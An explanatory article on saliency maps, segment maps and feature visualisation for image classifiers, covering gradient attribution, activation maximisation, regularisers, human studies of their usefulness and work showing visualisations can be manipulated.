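# Saliency maps, segment maps and feature visualisation as explanations of image classifiers

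## What is a saliency explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "Labrador retriever" or "malignant". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its outputs mostly match the labels people gave to a large collection of example pictures. Nobody writes rules for telling a Labrador from a wolf, and training produces no explanation of why the final numbers work.

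A saliency explanation supplies a small part of that account. It is a picture, called a saliency map, that is aligned with the photograph and is bright where the pixels or regions most influenced the classifier's output. If the map for a photograph of a dog is bright over the dog's head, a viewer will naturally conclude that the classifier recognised the dog by its head. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a tumour in a medical scan will draw a similar conclusion. Much of the research on saliency concerns whether such conclusions are sound, and following it requires a rough understanding of how a classifier gets from pixels to a category.

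### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers devised most of the older saliency methods for a kind of classifier called a convolutional neural network, which sends this grid through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the stage before and calculates new ones.

A convolutional layer computes each new number from a small window of the grid. It multiplies the values in the window by a small set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same filter at every other position. A filter applied everywhere in this way is called a channel, and one can think of it as a single feature detector. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges, and channels in later layers to things like fur or a floppy ear. The strength of a channel's response at one position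 is called an activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures all the activations of a layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel.

Two operations, ReLU and pooling, usually accompany the filters. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutional layers would amount to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each small neighbourhood with a single value, which is the largest value in max-pooling and the mean in average pooling. The last layers then combine the numbers from all positions into one number for each category, called the class score or logit.

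One example of an image classifier is the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 channels and the other four with 256, and it outputs 1,000 class scores, one for each category in a recognition contest built on the ImageNet collection of photographs. After training on 1.2 million labelled pictures, its highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Classifiers have improved a great deal since, but convolutional networks still compute scores from pixels in the same way.

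A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, if the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 88%. If a change to the picture lowers the "wolf" score to 0 and leaves the "dog" score at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to about 99%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used class scores when they wanted pictures that concerned only one class. For the same reason, it matters for any map whether its maker used scores or probabilities.

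The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. If the gradient is negative, raising the pixel's value slightly lowers the score.

A toy classifier with two pixels, *a* and *b*, illustrates the limits of using gradients to measure importance. If the score is 3*a* − 2*b*, the gradients are 3 and −2 for every picture, and they can fairly be read as the importance of the two pixels. Suppose the score then passes through a ReLU, so that it is 3*a* − 2*b* when that is positive and zero otherwise. For a picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the score is 1 and the gradients are still 3 and −2. For a picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the weighted sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. Small changes to either pixel leave the score at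 0, so both gradients are zero, but setting *b* to zero would raise the score to 3. The gradients therefore depend on the picture and describe only tiny changes to it, so a pixel can matter a lot, as *b* does in the second picture, and still have a gradient of zero.

A real network contains a very large number of such ReLUs, but there is no need to nudge the pixels one at a time. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass, starting at the score and multiplying rates of change as it works back through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but for an explanation the weights stay fixed and only the effect of the pixels matters.

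### Two questions about a classifier

Attribution methods divide responsibility for a model's output among its inputs or hidden units. They can show which parts of a particular photograph mattered for a particular score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method for inputs as a function that takes a model and one input and returns an importance score for each feature of that input. When the features are pixels, the scores form an image called a saliency map. Each map is specific to one photograph and, for most methods, to one class, so a photograph of a dog next to a cat should have one map for "dog" and a different one for "cat".

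Researchers usually use a feature visualisation to show what a channel, or a whole class, responds to in general. They make this synthetic image by changing an input step by step to raise a chosen activation or class score (activation maximisation). The process doesn't require a photograph. Some results look like patches of fur or heaps of dog faces, and others don't look like anything recognisable.

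Saliency maps and feature visualisations often use the same gradient. A simple saliency map displays the gradient computed for a photograph. To make a feature visualisation, one repeatedly computes the gradient and alters the image in its direction.

Feature visualisations and saliency maps give different information, so neither can replace the other. If a feature visualisation shows floppy ears, this is some evidence that the network has a detector for floppy ears, but no evidence that the detector helped to classify a particular photograph. If a saliency map of that photograph is bright over the ears, the ears had some influence on the classification, but the map does not show whether the network responded to their shape, texture or colour. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish the question of what a network detects from the question of which parts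 of an image influenced its output. They also warn that the field's terminology had not settled, and that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Readers of older papers therefore have to check which kind of picture they are looking at.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) sorts explanations by scope. Local explanations concern a single prediction, global ones concern the decision logic of the whole model, and "semi-local" ones concern what the examples of a class have in common. A saliency map is local. A synthetic image for the class "dog" fits best in the semi-local group, because it covers only one of the classifier's 1,000 classes.

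### Three works, 2009 to 2018

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), a technical report from the University of Montreal, contains no saliency maps, although histories of them sometimes begin with it. Erhan and colleagues looked for the input that makes a given hidden unit, a unit inside the network, respond most. Unlike the classifiers in later work, their networks were deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn the regularities of their data without labels. The data were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. For the digits, they show results from before any training with labels, but they remark that the same procedures gave similar results afterwards. They left convolutional networks and larger images to future work.

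Simonyan and colleagues continued that work four years later with a convolutional network trained on labelled images. Each output unit of such a network corresponds to a known class, so it is obvious which unit to study to see, for example, how the network represents a dalmatian. Their paper contains both feature visualisations and saliency maps. The feature visualisations are synthetic images of classes, made with the 2009 method. The "image-specific class saliency maps" come from the gradient of a class score at a given photograph, and for these they cite a different forerunner, work by Baehrens and colleagues from 2010 on explaining individual decisions of Bayesian classifiers.

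By 2018 researchers had many versions of both techniques but mostly studied them separately. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined them in interactive displays to show what a network detects in an image and how much each detection contributes to the answer. Researchers still use the 2013 gradient map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares it, under the name "Saliency", with 12 other methods on eight modern networks.

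### Other things called saliency and attention

The word "saliency" is older than any of this, and in computer vision it has two other common meanings.

"Saliency" can also refer to where people look in a picture. Models of visual saliency predict this, and researchers test them against recorded eye movements. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) uses, among other data, 700 images with the eye movements of 15 viewers for each. It also compares the same network trained on the same images for two tasks, predicting gaze and classifying scenes, and finds that the internal representations changed mostly because of the task. A network trained to predict gaze gives special weight to heads because people look at them, but this doesn't show which regions affect a scene classifier's score.

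The other meaning of saliency concerns objects. Salient object detection aims to find the most prominent object in a picture, and prominence is again a matter of human judgement. *What is a salient object?* (2014) treats this task separately from gaze prediction. It examines which object people choose when asked directly, and how far those choices agree with their eye movements.

A saliency map of a classifier should mark whatever changes the class score. In a photograph of a husky in the snow, that might be the snow. For the same photograph, a gaze model should mark the husky's face, and a salient object detector should mark the whole husky. From here on, "saliency map" refers only to the classifier kind.

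"Attention" causes more trouble because it has a loose meaning and a technical one. People often say, figuratively, that a convolutional network "attends to" the dog's head. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and has no component that directs processing to one place over another, so the phrase can only mean that some map is bright over the head.

A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, computes an actual quantity called attention. It cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Many versions add another token that gathers information for the classification. In each layer, the network updates every token with a mixture of information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. An image overlaid with these weights looks very much like a saliency map.

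An attention weight, however, gives a patch's share in one mixture at one layer, not its effect on a class score. That effect also depends on what the patch contributes and on everything that later layers do with it. The weight isn't tied to a class either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a display of raw attention is the same whether one wants to explain "malignant" or "benign". Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, has the same limitation. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of their eight networks, because the others lack the necessary token. On that network it produced the most stable maps of all the methods, in that small changes to the input hardly altered them. But the brightest point of the map fell within a rectangle around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random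 point.

### Segments, localisation and faithfulness

Pixels are awkward units for an explanation because people learn little from being told that a single pixel mattered. A segment map divides the image into regions, and each region can then be assigned an importance as a whole. The regions may have names, such as "dog" and "grass", if a person or a program has outlined the objects. They may also be superpixels, which are small patches of adjacent, similar pixels that an algorithm finds without identifying the objects in the picture. LIME, one of the methods in the 2026 comparison, alters various combinations of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. A segment map contains no information about the classifier, so the importance of each region has to come from an attribution method.

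People judge a map, whether over pixels or segments, by two different standards, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Localisation is how well the map matches the position of an annotated object. Nishankar and colleagues measure it in two ways on 1,000 photographs. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies within the rectangle around the object. This is an easy test, because the average rectangle covers 59% of the picture. Grad-CAM, a popular method that draws coarse maps from a late layer of the network, scores a perfect 1.00 on three of the eight networks. The stricter measure is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. On the same three networks, Grad-CAM's share is between 51% and 60%, and none of the six methods scored this way exceeds 60% on any network. A map of random values would get about 18%.

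The 40% or more that lies off the object may mean that the maps are poor, or that the classifiers use the background and the maps correctly show this. Measuring localisation cannot settle which is true, because it compares the map with the object and not with what the classifier uses.

Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what changes the classifier's output. Poolpol and colleagues state a demanding version, in which an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. There is no known correct map to compare against, so, as *HiLRP* (2026) notes, researchers use substitute tests, and the usual one for faithfulness is to perturb, or deliberately change, part of the image. If the bright regions matter, removing them should lower the classifier's confidence more than removing other regions does.

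In practice, saliency maps that look right to a person can differ in how faithfully they reflect what the classifier does. Poolpol and colleagues trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and compared several kinds of saliency map. In malignant cases, most of the maps made for a specific class highlighted the lesion, so nearly all of them would have passed a check by eye. They then removed patches of the scans, starting with those each map ranked most important, and averaged the classifier's confidence as patches were removed. A lower average means that confidence fell faster and the map was more faithful. Across the test scans, the average was 0.336 for Grad-CAM, about 0.445 for GMAR and 0.512 for removal in random order. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the methods may well rank differently for a stronger one. Its low accuracy doesn't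 prevent a map from being faithful, though, because faithfulness depends on how well the map reflects the classifier's behaviour, even when the classifier is wrong about the disease.

A faithful map can also localise the lesion poorly. Suppose a classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A faithful map of that classifier would be bright in the corner and dark over the lesion. It would be more useful than a map that highlighted the lesion, because it would show that the classifier relies on the mark.

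## What input does a unit or a class respond to most?

Each weight in a network's first layer applies to one pixel, so displaying a first-layer filter as a small picture shows what it detects, such as an edge. The weights of later layers apply to the outputs of other units, and displaying them reveals very little. One alternative is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this but noticed two problems. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and work out what they have in common. Also, only part of each photograph may activate the unit, with nothing to show which part. They instead searched among all possible inputs, including ones that no camera would produce.

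### Activation maximisation

Write *h*(*x*) for the activation of the chosen unit when the input is *x*. Erhan and colleagues took this to be the weighted sum that enters the unit, plus a constant, and looked for

*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ.

The norm ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number.

Take a unit with two input pixels, *a* and *b*, and weights 3 and 4, so that its activation is *h* = 3*a* + 4*b*. Without a limit on the input's norm there is no best input, because scaling up the pixels can always raise the activation. For example, (6, 8) gives 50 and (60, 80) gives 500. If the norm must be 1, the input (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and two equal pixels of about 0.71 give 4.95. The best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This is the weight vector divided by its norm, so for a unit in the first layer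 the method only returns the filter, which could have been displayed directly.

Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. In the two-pixel case, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. If we start from (1, 0) and add a tenth of the gradient, we get (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling this to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29) and raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. A second step raises it to 4.56, and further steps bring it toward 5. The gradient of a deeper unit changes from one input to the next, and the ascent may end at a local maximum, an input where no small change raises the activation although a better input exists elsewhere. A different starting point could then lead to a different picture.

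Erhan and colleagues tested how often different starting points lead to different pictures. They trained deep belief networks and autoencoders on 2.5 million distorted digits and on 100,000 natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit, they started from nine random sets of pixel values, rescaled the input after every step to the average norm of the data, and stopped when the activation was barely rising. Most starts led to roughly the same picture and similar final activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed the finished pictures to other units, and each picture mostly activated the unit they had made it for. Some third-layer pictures for the digits looked like pseudo-digits, and some autoencoder units trained on the natural patches seemed to detect corners.

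Erhan and colleagues compared the pictures from activation maximisation with the results of two other techniques. The first fixes a unit of a deep belief network at 1, lets the network generate inputs, and averages them. For digits, the averages almost always looked like a whole digit or two superimposed digits, while activation maximisation gave something more like fragments. They thought the fragments might be more accurate, because all the other units also help to shape a generated example. The second technique, published by Lee and colleagues in 2008, adds up the filters of the previous layer, weighted by the strength of their connections to the unit. It is quick, but it ignores the nonlinear steps between layers, and its pictures contained only parts of what activation maximisation found. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximisation because its results looked better, but they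 admitted that they had no objective measure for comparing the three.

On larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, climbs from different starting points no longer converged on a single picture, and the generated examples varied so much that their average was meaningless. The researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple data. Photographs are far more complex than these patches, so for a modern classifier it is safest to treat any one picture as one of many that the search could have produced.

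### Images of whole classes

For their class images, Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. If *S*(*I*) is the score of a class for an image *I*, they looked for the image that maximises

*S*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖².

The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalises an image with a large norm. In the two-pixel example, the objective is 3*a* + 4*b* − λ(*a*² + *b*²), and setting its derivatives to zero gives the maximum at *a* = 3/(2λ) and *b* = 4/(2λ). With λ = 2.5 the answer is again (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.25 it is (6, 8), which is the same pattern at ten times the contrast.

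They started from an image of zeros. They had trained the network on photographs after subtracting the average training image from each, so an input of zeros represents that average image. Afterwards, they added the average back to the result.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the class score rather than the probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that scores gave better pictures, but they were less sure why. It may be harder to optimise through the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities.

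### Why the search produces noise

A classifier learns from photographs, and its training doesn't teach it how to respond to the far larger number of pixel grids that look nothing like photographs. A search that can change every pixel will end up among those grids if they score higher. *Feature Visualization* shows that simply optimising the pixels produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns to which the network responds strongly, even when the step size is carefully tuned. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a classifier go wrong. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand what causes the patterns, but they thought that pooling, and convolutions that skip positions, were partly responsible because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

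A limit on the norm cannot prevent this. In a row of four pixels with the values 1, 1, −1, −1 and in one with the values 1, −1, 1, −1, the squares add up to 4. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty is therefore the same for both, although the first row is a clean edge and the second is the kind of rapid alternation that makes a picture unreadable. Much of the later work, including papers by Yosinski and colleagues in 2015 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2016, was on finding better constraints, or regularisers.

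Some regularisers suppress fine detail directly. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which come to 2 for the edge and 6 for the flicker. Blurring the picture after each step has a similar effect. But real edges also consist of fine detail, so these methods suppress them along with the noise. A filter that smooths areas but preserves strong edges does slightly better.

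Other regularisers randomly shift, rotate or resize the picture a little before each step, so the search keeps only what raises the activation despite these changes. The flicker in the four-pixel row depends on exact alignment with the network's filters, and a one-pixel shift reverses it but leaves an ear recognisable. For most pictures in *Feature Visualization*, each of the 2,560 steps included a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of size of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

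Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined these movements with a different way of storing the picture. Their program stores it as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the waves, which are scaled so that the search doesn't favour fine detail over broad shapes. The combination produced much better pictures. It remained unclear whether the change in storage only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures, but it seemed to reduce the noise when every other regulariser was switched off.

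### When the realism comes from somewhere else

The most photographic results come from using a learned prior, a second model trained on real images. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts these numbers rather than the pixels, so the result stays close to what the generator can produce.

Suppose a unit responds only to the texture of fur. A search over pixels might produce a sheet of fur. A generator trained on photographs of animals, which rarely show fur alone, may well add a face and perhaps a lawn. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects dogs, although the face came from the generator. The realism of a picture is therefore poor evidence about the classifier. *Feature Visualization* warns that it can be unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.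 *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), a paper on a newer method, describes this as a key drawback of generative priors.

A feature visualisation made with weak constraints is little affected by accidental correlations in the data, but it may show patterns that never occur in practice. Stronger constraints make the picture look more like real input, but they also reproduce the correlations found there. Choosing actual photographs from the dataset is the extreme case, since a photograph that activates an eye detector will nearly always show a whole face.

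### Units that respond to several things

Even a clear picture may show only part of what activates a unit. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also known as Inception V1. The optimised picture for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture rather like dog fur.

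The reward depends on how much the pictures differ in texture. For each picture, the program multiplies the responses of every pair of channels at each position and adds up the products over all positions. The resulting table shows which channels tend to respond together, regardless of where in the picture they do so. The program lowers the objective when two pictures have similar tables. However, rewarding difference can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes.

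Some units respond to inputs with no common theme. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Someone who had seen only a picture of a cat's face for this unit, and then found the unit active for a photograph of a car, could easily have reported that the network had detected a cat in the photograph.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such units as a sign that a single unit may be the wrong thing to visualise. One can also maximise a weighted combination of units, which they call a direction in activation space. They found that the images for random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than those for single units. They had no good way to choose which directions to visualise.

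### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

For more than ten years, researchers judged these pictures mainly by looking at them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict a channel's response. Participants saw two photographs, one that activates a channel of Inception V1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. They also saw reference images for the same channel, which were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in some trials and other photographs from the two ends of the channel's activation range in others.

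With synthetic references, the ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, and without any references people did little better than that. With photographs as references, they chose correctly in 92% of trials and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones, so a biased choice of examples in publications doesn't explain the result.

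Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because the test images are photographs as well. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so a test should use natural images. That seems right for explaining a classifier's decisions about photographs, but it is less convincing for predicting how the network would treat unusual input.

A better defence of synthetic images is that they can help separate the feature that activates a unit from features that merely appear with it. *Feature Visualization* gives this as its main argument for optimisation. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit needs, but a synthetic image might. Questions of this kind from reviewers and audiences about the 2020 results led to a second study.

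In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. They were recruited online, in five groups of 50.

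| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. The two lead researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so inattention can't explain the low scores. Someone who saw no reference images could score 63% by choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object.

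The experiment is a fair test of the causal claim. One weakness, which Zimmermann and colleagues mention, is that the squares have a fixed size and shape. A large square over a dog's eye also covers much of its face, so the task may miss the fine distinctions that synthetic images should help with most.

Both studies used Inception V1, the network for which researchers had tuned the method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the simpler task, choosing between two photographs, for 767 units from nine networks, including a vision transformer, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt, and two networks trained on 400 million images. They adjusted the optimisation for each network so that the synthetic images would activate the units to a comparable degree. They collected more than 130,000 responses and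 kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for all nine networks. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and people's scores with synthetic images tended to fall as the networks became more accurate. With synthetic images, people scored much higher on a version of ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) trained to resist adversarial examples than on the ordinary version, though photographs still helped more. This improvement fits the idea that adversarial examples and the noise in feature visualisations have a common source.

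The most damaging result came from making the task slightly harder. In the easy version, the two test photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very strong. People's performance fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with reference photographs. The less extreme test photographs might activate the unit for a different reason, in which case the references would no longer apply. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate cluster of activations at the top of the range and found only a smooth decline. This makes a different reason less likely, though a polysemantic unit could respond to two unrelated things without leaving a gap between their activations.

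### Visualisations that mislead

A person may fail these tests because the picture is hard to read. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the picture has to match the unit's normal behaviour. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing what the unit does on relevant test data.

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered networks so that feature visualisation no longer showed what a unit responds to in photographs. Feature visualisation starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and at every stage a simple classifier can tell its images from photographs. They added such a classifier to Inception V1 and used it to control what each unit responds to. A unit still responds to the same things in photographs, such as feathers, but it responds to something else in images that look synthetic, so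 the search produces a picture of that instead. They could exchange the pictures of all the units in the last layer, or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no added classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added components to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

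Nobody suggests that ordinary networks contain such switches, and installing one requires access to the network. The result matters for audits because a company could in principle hide a feature of its model from a regulator who relied on these pictures. It also shows that a convincing visualisation can come from a network that behaves very differently on photographs.

To see whether something similar happens in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception V1 processes visualisations of its classes with how it processes photographs. They measured the similarity of the activations at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisation of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as to photographs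 of any other class. In the last third, the similarity rose.

Their conclusion that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images is a little too strong. A picture that isolates what matters for "cat" will leave out the sofas and carpets of real cat photographs, so we should expect some difference. They accept that early layers, which respond to edges and colours, may differ. But the mismatch extends into middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where we would expect more agreement if the visualisation contained the parts the network uses to recognise cats. At the very least, the check shows that a visualisation can reach a high class score by a different route through the network than photographs do.

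Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what such pictures can guarantee about neural networks in general. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. If they guess the midpoint between the two values for every other input, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. No way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the function's value for a new image is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

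The two-pixel unit shows why. Suppose each pixel can now take any value from 0 to 1, as in their proof, instead of the norm being fixed. The units 3*a* + 4*b* and 4*a* + 3*b* then both have a maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the input (0, 1), the first gives 4, which is nearer the maximum, and the second gives 3, which is nearer the minimum. With the norm fixed at 1, the best inputs would have been (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so whether the visualisations distinguish these two simple units depends on the constraint.

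The theorem establishes that some other function would have the same visualisation, but not how often trained networks contain such functions. The 82% result in the 2020 experiment shows that people can learn something from the pictures, at least about extreme cases. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the method is useful for exploration but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend always looking at dataset examples, as *Feature Visualization* had already done when it checked the fur detector against photographs.

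### Newer networks and newer methods

Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, so researchers first have to decide what to maximise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) treats a given position in the patches' tokens, such as the 300th number, as a channel and combines its values over all patches. Class scores can be maximised directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes MACO, which also stores the picture as a sum of waves but fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of photographs. The search can then only shift the waves, which prevents it from accumulating fine detail.

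Görgün and colleagues found that MACO and the 2017 method still produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method, VITAL, changes a synthetic image until its activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. If a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 for the synthetic image and 2, 9 and 4 for a reference image, the program sorts both sets and pairs them by rank. The 5 should then become 9, the 1 should become 2 and the 3 should become 4. Sorting discards the positions, so only the number of strong and weak responses matters. A picture tiled with fifty eyes would have too many strong responses in an eye channel, so the method discourages it.

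Researchers tested whether the pictures were recognisable by giving them to CLIP, a separate network that matches images with descriptions, and counting how often it classified them correctly.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 69% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| VITAL | 67% | 64% | 68% | 56% |
| MACO | 13% | 7% | 4% | 18% |
| 2017 method | 7% | 3% | 2% | 10% |

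The last two columns are for vision transformers. The older methods also did badly when the visualised network itself classified the pictures. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of the 2017 method's pictures to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. The 2017 method's search had raised the intended class's score, but evidently another class could still score higher. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also matched class names and reference images better, and people's own descriptions of them came closer to the correct class.

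These are large improvements in legibility. Matching the activations of real images in several layers also addresses the kind of mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured, although Görgün and colleagues do not cite their paper. But VITAL's realism comes from the reference images, which raises the same difficulty as a learned prior. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class, and the quantity that the program minimises does not include the class score. If most photographs of a breed of dog show grass, the optimisation will favour images that reproduce the responses to grass, whether or not those responses affect the score.

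Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network, so they weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, using an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, a channel responds strongly to the background of a photograph but has little relevance to a unit that detects ears, so the weighting keeps the background out of the visualisation. The accuracy of the visualisation then depends on the accuracy of the attribution.

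## How does a gradient become a map of important pixels?

Besides making images of whole classes, Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score to rank the pixels of a single photograph by their influence on that score.

### From a linear score to a map

Their derivation starts with a classifier so simple that the ranking is obvious. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

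*S*(*I*) = *w*·*I* + *b*.

Here *I* is the image written as one long list of numbers, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product *w*·*I* multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the results. Changing a pixel with a weight of 5 or −5 moves the score much more than making the same change to a pixel with a weight of 0.1, so we can rank the pixels by the size of their weights, ignoring sign.

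A deep network has no such list of weights, because the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the picture. Near a particular photograph *I*₀, however, a linear function can stand in for the network. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *S*(*I*₀) + *w*·(*I* − *I*₀),

where *w* is now the gradient of the score at *I*₀. Collecting the constants gives *w*·*I* + *b* again, so the gradient can play the part of the weights.

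Suppose the score is *a*² + *b* and a picture has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The score is 10, the gradients are 6 and 1, and the approximation is 6*a* + *b* − 9. If *a* rises to 3.1, the approximation gives 10.6 and the true score is 10.61. If *a* falls to 0, the approximation gives −8 and the true score is 1. The gradients are therefore a good guide to small changes but can be a very bad guide to large ones, such as deleting a pixel.

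A colour photograph has three gradients at each pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues drop the minus signs and keep the largest of the three numbers. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets the value 0.9. The saliency map is the grid of these values, one per pixel, displayed in shades of grey.

Computing the map takes only one backward pass through a classifier trained on ordinary labels, without outlines of objects. Simonyan and colleagues' network classified a photograph from ten cropped and mirrored versions of it, so in their paper they made a map for each version and averaged the ten.

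They also expect the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. This does not follow from the derivation, which does not involve objects, but it is a reasonable guess. They used it to find objects by feeding the maps to a segmentation program called GraphCut.

### Gradients as explanations before 2013

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues had already proposed explaining a single decision by a gradient, for classifiers of any kind, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in a journal in 2010). At the time, researchers mostly asked which features matter across a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues instead took the gradient of the class probability at one example and called it the explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much.

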